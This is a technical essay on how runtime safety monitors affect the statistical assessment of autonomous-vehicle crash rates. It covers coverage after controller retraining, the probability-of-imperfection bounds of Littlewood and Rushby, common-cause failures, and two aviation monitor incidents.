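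The saving would also recur each time engineers retrain the controller without changing the cage. The cage's coverage seems to stay the same, so each update would require only another 36,900 miles of testing.

The 36,900 challenges have to be representative, meaning that they come in the same mix the controller would create on the road. The team can't collect them from ordinary driving, because a controller that creates one hazardous situation every 10,000 miles would need 369 million miles to produce that many, which is more than the direct test. The team therefore has to stage them on a track or in a simulator. But the controller passed its road test by creating no hazardous situations, so the team has no real examples to copy.

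The challenges must also be independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence that a failure-free record gives. For example, a cage that stops for 36,900 slightly different stalled trucks has passed far fewer than 36,900 independent tests.

### Coverage depends on the controller

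Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe the argument for testing the controller and the cage separately and multiplying the results, and call this solution "illusory". They object that the cage's coverage depends on which hazardous situations the controller creates. A new controller can therefore change the coverage even if the cage is unchanged.

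The objection goes back to *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010), which showed that checkers are as hard to assess as systems that run several independently written versions of a program. Engineers had long argued about whether running several versions makes a system reliable, because the versions may fail on the same inputs, but most of them accepted checkers as obviously good practice.

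In Popov and Strigini's model, a given checker either catches or misses a given wrong output in a given situation. Coverage is the average of these hits and misses, weighted by how often the checked component produces that output in that situation. Changing the component changes the weights, so coverage can in principle take any value between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini conclude that measuring a checker in isolation is "suspect or meaningless".

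Even with a fixed controller, multiplying the two results can give the wrong crash rate if the team tests the cage on the wrong mix of situations. Suppose a car does half its driving by day and half at night. By day, the controller creates 20 hazardous situations per million miles and the cage misses 0.2% of them. At night, the controller creates 180 and the cage misses 1.8%. The averages are 100 hazardous situations and 1%, so a team that runs half its cage tests by day and half at night predicts one crash per million miles. The true rate is 1.64, the average of 0.04 by day and 3.24 at night.

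If the controller had its trouble by day instead, with 180 hazardous situations against 20 at night, the averages would be the same but the true figure would be only 0.36. Popov and Strigini express the difference as a covariance:

crash rate = average h × (1 − average c) − covariance of h and c

If the cage is weakest in the same conditions as the controller, the covariance is negative and the crash rate is higher than the simple product. Nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the simple product isn't a safe upper limit on the crash rate.

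The formula h × (1 − c) still holds exactly when c is the coverage of this cage on this controller's own hazardous situations. Later work on monitors uses measures that depend on both the monitor and the system it monitors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), for example, defines a monitor's "safety gain" by comparing the monitored system with the same system unmonitored.

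Some coverage figures measured in testing also hold in normal use. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. Engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which produces faults more often without changing their mix, so the measured coverage should hold in normal use. This doesn't work for artificial bugs planted in software, because there is no reason to expect their mix to match that of real bugs. Staged hazards have the same problem unless the team has good reason to believe that the controller produces such hazards in the same proportions.

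### What retraining can do to the product

Suppose the car has a cage that can only brake and a radar that only points ahead, and its controller creates 10,000 hazardous situations in 100 million miles. In 9,999 of them, the controller fails to slow down for something in its lane, and the cage stops the car. In the other, the car drifts into a truck alongside, which the cage can't prevent. That is one crash in 100 million miles, or 10⁻⁸ per mile, as the maker claimed.

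Engineers then retrain the controller on pictures of pale trucks, and it now creates only 1,000 hazardous situations over the same distance. These still include the drift that the cage misses, so the cage now misses one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the crash rate is still 10⁻⁸. A team that multiplied the new h by the cage's old miss rate would report 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the actual rate.

The crash rate could also be higher. Suppose the retrained controller has learned to swerve around stopped vehicles and sometimes misjudges the gap. It still creates only 1,000 hazardous situations, but the cage misses ten of them, so h is 10⁻⁵, 1 − c is 10⁻² and the crash rate is 10⁻⁷.

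| Per 100 million miles | Hazardous situations | Crashes | Crashes predicted from the old coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining removes only hazards that the cage catches | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Retraining also adds hazards that the cage misses | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the final system is ten times more dangerous even though the controller on its own is ten times safer. The separate tests would not reveal the added danger. A controller with h at 10⁻⁵ has a 69% chance of driving 36,900 miles without a hazardous situation, while the old controller, with h at 10⁻⁴, had a 2.5% chance. The cage would pass its old set of challenges as before, since neither has changed.

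Popov and Strigini identify one kind of change that can't do this damage. If the new version handles some situations that the old one got wrong, and gets nothing wrong that the old one handled, the final system can only become safer. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small repair to conventional code meets this condition. This is much harder to argue for retraining, because it adjusts a network's numbers all at once.

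### An experiment with five controllers and one cage

Terrosi and colleagues found no earlier study of how training a controller affects its monitor, so they ran one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that converted sensor data directly into driving commands. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, and saved it at five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5.

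The cage compared two successive scans from a simulated lidar to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the gap fell below the braking distance. It used no machine learning, and the controller did not use the lidar.

Each controller drove 2,400 trips in a simulated town. The trips started from 150 points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Each trip went through a series of random locations and ended at the last one or at the first crash. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

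A cage that brakes early for no reason can distort the measurement of coverage, because the car may then arrive a few seconds later and never meet the hazard. To avoid this, Terrosi and colleagues recorded every action of the controller driving alone, then replayed the trip exactly with the cage switched on. The cage could raise alerts throughout, but the brakes responded only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage was the fraction of the recorded crashes that the car avoided with the cage on.

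Two seconds is a reasonable window. At its top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers 28 metres in that time, and it would need about 23 metres to stop with the delay and deceleration assumed in the stalled-truck example. But the cut-off is a crude way to identify false alarms, because an alert three seconds before a real crash counts as false.

The same problem arises on real roads, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite the replay as one way to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but caution that any such reconstruction depends on the model behind it. The model has to supply how other road users would have reacted, which no recording contains.

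The table gives crashes per kilometre for each controller alone, the cage's coverage, and crashes per kilometre for the two together.

| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Controller alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | With cage | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | Controller alone | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
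| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | With cage | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| More vehicles | Controller alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | With cage | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| More of both | Controller alone | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | With cage | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

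At every level of traffic, C5 was the safest controller on its own, but the cage caught a smaller share of its hazards than of any other controller's. With more vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the cage but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four levels, the car with the cage had 0.154 crashes per kilometre under C2 and 0.174 under C5. Using the cage's coverage measured on C2 to predict the crash rate for C5 would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

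Some results in the table support the advocates' case. The cage prevented more than half of the crashes of every controller. From C1 to C2, the controller's crash rate in light traffic almost halved while coverage stayed at 76%, so the coverage figure measured with C1 would have given the right answer for C2. The car with C5 and the cage was also safer than the car with C1 and the cage at all four traffic levels. In six of the 40 possible comparisons between two controllers in the same traffic, the car with the safer controller was less safe once both cars had the cage. Four of those six comparisons are between C2 and C5.

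Terrosi and colleagues report no margins of error, but the number of trips allows a rough estimate. Each column is based on at most 600 trips, and therefore at most 600 crashes, per traffic level, so each coverage figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. A drop from 75% to 60% is far too large to be chance. The 18% rise in crashes is less certain. Its standard error is about 12 percentage points, and in light traffic the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could come from rounding alone. C5 with the cage did worse than C2 at all four traffic levels, which makes the reversal more believable, though still less certain than the fall in coverage.

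The larger doubt is whether these results apply to a real vehicle. Even C5 crashed about every three and a half kilometres in light traffic, roughly 50 million times as often as the 10⁻⁸ target allows. The results come from one network, trained once, in an old version of a simple simulator. A mature controller might differ so little between updates that coverage barely changes. Its remaining hazards might also all be strange ones, which a simple cage is most likely to miss. The replay also left out every crash the cage might cause, so its results were biased in the cage's favour.

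Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, and say it does not show whether such surprises will be common or rare in real vehicles. The result is enough to invalidate a safety argument that assumes constant coverage, but not to estimate how wrong that argument would usually be.

Earlier results from the same project suggest how much the size of the effect can vary. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported coverage of 75%, 82%, 75%, 77% and 74% for five successive controllers, with no sharp drop at the end. No one appears to have replicated the work. The paper's repository record lists six citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

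### Limits that hold for any controller

A maker could get around the objection by showing that the cage's failure rate stays below some limit whatever controller it is paired with. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when such a limit exists. Their theorem is close to a mathematical version of the malicious-controller test. The controller may know the true state of the world and the full list of actions that the cage would allow, and it may pick the worst of them. The limit holds under four conditions:

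- Before each decision, the cage works out a whole set of permitted actions, and the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action is small.
- Every command to the brakes and steering passes through the cage.
- Engineers have verified a fallback, such as an emergency stop, for every state in which the cage may call on it.
- The cage's estimate of its surroundings has an error limit that holds however the controller drives.

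The chance of a safety violation during a trip is then at most Γ + Σε + η. Γ is the chance that the cage's estimate is ever wrong by more than its stated margin, Σε is the sum of the chances of an error in calculating each permitted set, and η is the risk remaining in the engineers' safety argument for the design. None of the three terms depends on the controller, so the maker can replace the controller without a new safety argument, as long as the estimate, the calculation and the fallback stay the same.

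The first condition rules out a common design, in which the cage tests each proposed action as it arrives. Suppose such a test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the controller responds to each rejection by proposing another action. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty. Many planners routinely generate a batch of candidates and retry, so this can happen even if the controller isn't malicious. A cage that can only brake fails the second condition, because steering commands bypass it.

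The drawback of this independence is that h drops out of the calculation. The limit has to hold for a controller that attempts something unsafe at every step, so the cage has to reach 10⁻⁸ per mile by itself, even if the actual controller rarely attempts anything unsafe. At 30 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, there are 1,200 decisions in a mile, so the chance of error in each would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹², which no test could show. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation with no randomness in it, which engineers can prove correct once, so that ε is zero. The remaining statistical risk then lies in the cage's estimate of its surroundings, for which the maker still needs evidence.

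A second theorem limits what any such cage can achieve with poor sensors. Radar echoes from an empty road under a bridge and from a stalled truck there may look much alike. Let δ measure how well the data distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Let α be the chance that the cage lets the car drive on when the truck is there, and β the chance that it stops the car when the road is empty. Then α + β + δ is at least 1. If δ is 0.2 and the maker wants the car to stop on an empty road no more than 5% of the time, the cage will let the car drive at a stalled truck at least 75% of the time. The designer can avoid this trade-off by slowing the car to a speed that is safe in both cases, or reduce it by improving the sensors. Wan and colleagues offer only proofs and did not try the scheme on a vehicle.

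A less demanding way to set a lower bound on coverage is to sort hazardous situations into kinds, measure coverage for each kind and use the lowest figure. Whatever mix of kinds a new controller produces, overall coverage can't be lower than coverage of the worst kind, so the covariance no longer matters. With 20 kinds, showing that the cage misses fewer than one in 10,000 of each, at 97.5% confidence for all of them together, takes about 67,000 challenges per kind, or 1.3 million in total, which is realistic for a simulator.

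The method is weak because it requires a complete list of the kinds of crash, and coverage within each kind has to stay the same when the controller changes. A retrained network may crash in a way that nobody listed. For the cage that can only brake, the list would also have to include sideways collisions, where coverage is close to zero, so the lowest coverage figure would be useless.

### After a software update

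Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and cage together, quantitatively, every time the learned component changes. They call this much more onerous than the separate assessment that others often advocate. The proof about the cage's code and the bench tests of its radar and brakes stay valid as long as nobody changes those parts.

The tester has to measure h again for the new controller, which in the example means another 36,900 miles. The tester also has to measure coverage again, using hazardous situations that the new controller creates. The old challenges are still worth running because they can expose a fault in the connection between controller and cage. However, they can't contain hazards that the old controller never produced. If the controller and cage exchange data, as they do in certified control, the tester also has to test that exchange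 with the new version.

In theory, this still greatly reduces the test driving required. A company that updates its software every month would drive about 443,000 miles a year to measure h, compared with 300 million miles to test a single version directly. Whether this reduces testing in practice depends on where the new challenges come from. The safest source is the new controller itself, driving in simulation until it has created 36,900 hazardous situations. At one per 10,000 miles, that takes 369 million simulated miles. But if the team can simulate that much realistic driving, it can switch on the cage and count crashes directly, so it gains nothing by multiplying the two figures.

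To gain something, the team has to use importance sampling, which means making rare situations occur more often in testing than on the road and weighting each result by how often the situation really occurs. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or very detailed data. After an update, the weights have to reflect the new controller's hazards, which are the hardest thing to know about it.

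Evidence from before the update might fill part of the gap. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after a change to the software or the decision model, earlier miles, real or simulated, may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is. Statisticians have tried to estimate how much evidence those miles still provide.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, examine a favourable case that they call unconditional improvement. The assessor believes, with probability φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Suppose the old version has a very long record without failures and the new version has driven n miles without one. The assessor can then be confident that the new version's failure rate is at most p, with a confidence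 of at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is a stricter rate that the assessor has some prior reason to think both versions meet. Before the new version has driven at all, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ. However many miles the old version has covered, they can't lift this guaranteed confidence above the assessor's confidence that the change was an improvement. With φ at 90%, p at 10⁻⁸ and ε at 10⁻⁹, the new version needs about 83 million failure-free miles of its own to reach 95%.

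Their example of a change that qualifies is adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor never causes a failure, the new system can fail only where the old one did, so a maker who adds a cage to a vehicle with a long record can make good use of that record. Retraining the controller behind an existing cage doesn't have this guarantee. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change made to improve a vehicle's performance doesn't necessarily make it safer. There may be a further difficulty, because in C2 and C5 even a real improvement in the controller's safety would not have justified a high φ for the car as a whole.

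Old evidence can also lose most of its value when the vehicle doesn't change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

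Since no company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release, part of the testing has to happen afterwards. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a gradual rollout in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger one. This limits the harm that an unexpected drop in coverage could do, but the fleet still has to drive the miles. Those miles help measure coverage only if the company can tell which version of the controller produced each hazardous situation. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme that logs each of the monitor's decisions with the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data an analyst would need to judge whether the decision was right.

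## What follows if the cage is probably faultless?

Retraining can change how often the cage misses, so a maker can't multiply the controller's rate of hazardous situations by a separately measured miss rate. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) instead multiply by the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If engineers can make that probability small, the product is a valid upper limit on the rate of undetected failures.

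### Why two channels fail together

Engineers call the parallel parts of a redundant system *channels*. In a car with a cage, the controller is one channel and the cage is the other. If different teams build the channels with different methods and sensors, the system is *diverse*, and one might hope that the channels fail independently.

The controller and the cage usually don't fail independently, because some situations are harder than others. A stretch of road where the controller fails is probably a difficult one, perhaps with low sun and spray from a lorry, so the cage is more likely to fail there too. Mathematical models from the 1980s showed that two teams working separately can still write programs that fail together, because both find the same cases difficult. Experiments with separately written programs confirmed that their failures are not independent.

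Neural networks show the same effect. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...?*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different training images, designs and starting values, the correlation between their errors was 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that they always fail together.) For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ,

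probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

If each channel fails on one image in 10,000, two independent channels would both fail on one image in 100 million. If their failures had a correlation of only 0.01, both would fail on about one in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, both would fail on one in 17,000, which is little better than a single channel.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so measuring it doesn't solve the problem. In their experiments, giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Those experiments used small academic image sets, though, and a camera network has less in common with a radar rule than with another camera network.

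Knowing that a system has two channels may also save little testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, compared an assessor who sees only whether the system fails with one who sees each channel's failures. Under one standard form for the assessor's initial beliefs, the extra information made no difference. In another example, the system passed 10,000 tests, although one channel failed ten times and the other five. Seeing the channel failures lowered the assessor's 95% upper bound on the system's failure probability from 2.9 to 1.8 in 10,000. They also report that research had found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between the channels' failures.

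### From failures to faults

The alternative grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all this code was correct, so the requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup system was hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as very probably true.

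Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Its *probability of imperfection*, p_B, is the probability that it isn't perfect. Perfection is a stronger claim than correctness. The cage that always brakes 48 metres from an obstacle meets its specification, but it isn't perfect, because the car can't stop in that distance on ice.

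A finished program either contains a critical fault or doesn't, so its "probability of imperfection" needs some interpretation. One interpretation is the share of programs with a critical fault among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job using the same methods. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, take a rough figure from a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program. All but six versions failed in extensive testing, which suggests a probability of imperfection of about 78%.

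A cage would need a far lower figure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a very simple channel with a formal proof, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If a final test reveals even one critical failure, the claim of perfection is false and engineers have to replace the channel.

### The bound, line by line

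Let f_A be the controller's rate of hazardous situations per mile (h in the earlier formula), and consider the chance of an undetected failure on a very short stretch of road.

1. P(controller fails and cage misses it) ≤ P(controller fails and cage is imperfect). A perfect cage never misses, so any cage that misses is imperfect. The right-hand side also includes cases in which an imperfect cage happens to work, so it can't be smaller.
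2. P(controller fails and cage is imperfect) = P(controller fails, given that the cage is imperfect) × P(cage is imperfect). This is the definition of conditional probability.
3. P(controller fails, given that the cage is imperfect) = P(controller fails). The cage either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same on every mile, so it reveals nothing about whether the controller will fail on this one.
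4. The probability of an undetected failure on this stretch is therefore at most P(controller fails) × p_B. Dividing by the length of the stretch gives the rate per mile:

**rate of undetected failures ≤ f_A × p_B**

Step 3 would be wrong if it used the cage's failures instead of its faults. A stretch of road where the cage fails is probably difficult, so the controller is more likely to fail there too. The presence of a fault somewhere in the cage is no evidence of how difficult any particular stretch is.

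After retraining the controller, the maker has to measure f_A again but can keep p_B, as long as the original claim that the cage is perfect didn't depend on how the old controller behaved. A perfect cage prevents a crash in every hazardous situation, so its coverage is 100% with any controller.

The drawback of the bound is that step 1 treats an imperfect cage as if it missed every failure, even if it would catch 99% of them.

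A similar argument can reduce the testing that a single component needs. The probability that a program fails is at most the probability that it has a fault multiplied by the probability that it fails if it has one. *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* applies this to nuclear protection software that must be shown to fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If other checks show that the chance of any fault is below one in ten, the tests only have to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. At 95% confidence, that reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from about 30,000 to 3,000.

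Confidence gained before a road test can also shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which prior confidence in a vehicle reduces the distance it must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. But if people die during the test, the paper's cautious method can require far more driving than the usual methods, as in an example with 43 deaths where it required 10 to 20 times as many miles.

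### What the assessor doesn't know

The proof treats f_A and p_B as known numbers, but in practice an assessor must estimate them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance in the world itself, such as whether a coin will land heads on the next toss, and it remains even if the coin's bias is known. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the world, such as not knowing the coin's bias, and more tosses reduce it.

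The failures and faults in step 3 are independent once the two numbers are fixed, but an assessor's beliefs about those numbers may be linked. For example, if the controller does badly in testing, the assessor may suspect that the company misunderstood what the car had to do, and so trust the cage less too.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding. If it happened, f_A is 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ per mile and p_B is 9.1 × 10⁻³. If it didn't, they are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The correct figure is the average of the two products, weighted by their probabilities, which is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. This is about eight times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by multiplying the average values of f_A and p_B, which are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

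Littlewood and Rushby handle this by putting doubts that affect both channels into a separate term and treating the remaining beliefs as independent. They argue that difficult situations no longer link the two channels, because a machine-checked proof covers hard cases as well as easy ones. This argument is reasonable for the cage's code but less convincing for the assumptions behind the proof, such as how well the tyres grip.

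Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts," doesn't require independent beliefs. If an assessor is 97.5% confident that f_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 97.5% confident that p_B is below 10⁻³, the two doubts of 2.5% add up to 5%, so the assessor can be at least 95% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸.

### Parts that both channels share

The practical bound has an extra term for common-cause failures, such as a fault in shared brakes or a shared power supply:

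**rate of missed failures ≤ M1 + F_A × P_B1**

M1 is the rate of missed failures due to shared mechanisms. F_A is the assessor's average estimate of the controller's failure rate, and P_B1 is the assessor's average estimate of the probability that the cage is imperfect. Both leave out anything already counted in M1. The 1 indicates missed failures, as opposed to false alarms.

Suppose F_A is 10⁻⁵ per mile, P_B1 is 10⁻³ and M1 is 10⁻⁷ per mile. The bound is then 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, and M1 contributes 91% of it. A much better proof that reduced P_B1 to 10⁻⁶ would lower the bound by only 9%, whereas halving M1 would lower it by 45%.

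M1 also determines how much testing is necessary. The table gives the failure-free miles for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Rate per mile | Failure-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| Controller creates a hazardous situation (F_A) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Shared mechanisms defeat both channels (M1) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Final system, tested directly | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 million |

Establishing M1 by driving takes longer than testing the final system directly. The same holds whenever a target rate is split into a sum, because each part is smaller than the total and a lower rate takes more miles to demonstrate. If the target is 10⁻⁸ and the maker allows half of it for M1, the road test for M1 takes 600 million miles, twice as many as the direct test.

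Under this bound, a cage therefore saves road testing only if the maker can establish M1 in another way. This is realistic for parts such as brakes and power supplies, because engineers can run them on a test bench for years of simulated use or rely on records from millions of ordinary cars with the same parts. It is harder when the shared weakness is a condition such as heavy rain, which may blind two different sensors at once.

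Good design can also make M1 smaller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the checking component a guard. It recommends analysing how well the guard is separated from the sensor it checks, since similar input data could make both fail together. The paper also considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guard, which needs more assurance than the learned sensor.

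Littlewood and Rushby believe that suitable design and assurance can make M1 very small. But they also mention that British nuclear assessors follow a recommended limit and don't accept claims below 10⁻⁵ per demand for common-cause failures, because some doubt always remains. A comparable limit for cars would cap what any cage could contribute, however good its proof.

### The bound for false alarms

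A cage that never let the car move would be perfect at preventing missed failures, so the maker also needs a limit on false alarms:

**rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + F_B2 × P_B2**

M2 is the rate of false alarms due to shared mechanisms. P_B2 is the probability that the cage has any fault that could cause a false alarm, and F_B2 is the rate of false alarms if it has one.

The bound on false alarms is harder to satisfy than the bound on missed failures. A missed failure can happen only when the controller fails, so the small number F_A reduces the bound on missed failures, but a false alarm can happen at any time while the cage is running. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a P_B1 of 10⁻³ is useful against missed failures, but that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm is dangerous. Failure-free tests of the monitor can relax this requirement. If they show that F_B2 is no more than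 10⁻³ per mile, a P_B2 of 10⁻³ is enough to keep the product of the two at or below 10⁻⁶ per mile.

To compare designs, they multiply each bound by the severity of that kind of failure and add the results. A modest claim is enough if a false alarm only makes a pilot check the fuel gauges, but the maker needs a much stronger one if a false alarm makes a car brake hard in front of a lorry.

### Two monitors that followed their rules

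On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power over the Netherlands and another began to fail. The pilots opened valves between the fuel tanks, the second engine recovered, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the aircraft had enough fuel, but not in the tanks that supplied those engines.

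Two computers controlled the fuel, and the one that reported better health was in charge. About three hours after take-off, that computer lost its ability to send commands and warnings, and the other didn't take over. A separate device could still detect when a tank was nearly empty, but the designers had programmed the aircraft's warning computer to ignore this backup signal unless both fuel computers had failed. At least one still appeared to be working, so the pilots received no warning. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended that the backup signal should always trigger the alarm.

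Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers restricted the backup to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data. Koopman and colleagues criticise the same weakness in cages that a controller can overrule.

The backup also checked a poor indicator of the danger. It would have triggered when the tank held about 700 to 840 kilograms, less than half an hour before the engine stopped. The tank had fallen below its normal level almost eight hours before the engine stopped, while more than five tonnes of fuel remained in the centre tank. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed. It could have warned the pilots much earlier, probably without many false alarms.

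The other case was a false alarm. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, and the pilots had only their standby instruments.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the display computers checked incoming data for implausible changes. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they reset themselves and ran a test in case the data were unreliable. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The Board recommended changing the software so that an upset couldn't trigger the reset.

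The monitor on Flight 903 worked exactly as specified, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the blank screens. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the claim of perfection should not extend to the choice of property the monitor checks. A roll rate above 40 degrees per second is a good sign of bad data in normal flight but a poor one in a stall. Because how well a property represents the real danger varies with the situation, engineers have to measure it as a reliability, which requires testing.

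They say the A340 case doesn't undermine their optimism about M1, because the A340's fuel system was an unsuitable design. That is a fair reading, but it means the bound is useful only if engineers recognise an unsuitable design before it fails.

### Can a car's cage be perfect?

A cage that can only brake can't stop the car from drifting into a truck alongside. If the cage is meant to prevent every crash the controller might cause, it is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1. The bound is then f_A, the same as for a car without a cage, even if the cage prevents most crashes.

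The maker can instead claim perfection for a narrower property, such as "whenever the radar reports an obstacle within 48 metres, the cage commands full braking." This is plausible for a program of a few dozen lines. But the crashes that the narrower property leaves out don't disappear, and the maker has to add them back:

crash rate ≤ U + M1 + F_A × P_B1

U is the rate of hazardous situations in which obeying the rule doesn't prevent a crash. These situations include sideways collisions, icy roads and trucks that the radar fails to report.

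Suppose one in 100 of the controller's hazardous situations is of this kind, so that U is 10⁻⁷ per mile. With the earlier values for the other terms, the total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, almost 50 times lower than the controller's own rate of 10⁻⁵, which is all the maker could claim without the proof. But showing by driving that U is 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million miles, more than the roughly 14 million needed to test the final system directly for 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

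A restricted operating domain could make U small by design. A slow shuttle in a fenced lane has no traffic beside it, and its operator can stop the service when the lane is icy. An argument based on a perfect cage is much more promising for such a shuttle than for a robotaxi in city traffic.

In most driving, U depends largely on perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that an autonomous vehicle builds its model of the world with machine learning, and that from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering, nobody can assure the model's accuracy. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they add that testing alone isn't enough when people need very high confidence in a system, so engineers must thoroughly understand how its critical components work. Engineers can understand a simple radar rule better than a neural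 network, but the rule still depends on the radar detecting the truck.

### Almost perfect

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection by calling a channel *quasi-perfect* if its failure probability is below a very small number ε, so that in practice it behaves like a perfect one. For a reactor protection system that is called on about twice a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime.

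If p_B is now the probability that the backup channel isn't even quasi-perfect, and p_A is the main channel's failure probability, then

probability that both fail ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The first term covers a quasi-perfect backup that still fails. It doesn't include p_A because the backup's few failures might all occur when the main channel fails too. The second term is the earlier bound and treats an inadequate backup as useless.

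This partly answers the objection that a cage with any known gap has a p_B of 1. A cage can still be quasi-perfect if it misses only a very rare event, such as a car falling from a bridge. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁹ crashes per mile with the current controller, f_A is 10⁻⁵ and p_B is 10⁻³. The bound is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, before adding M1. A braking cage that lets through sideways collisions at 10⁻⁷ per mile is not quasi-perfect, because that rate is 100 times ε.

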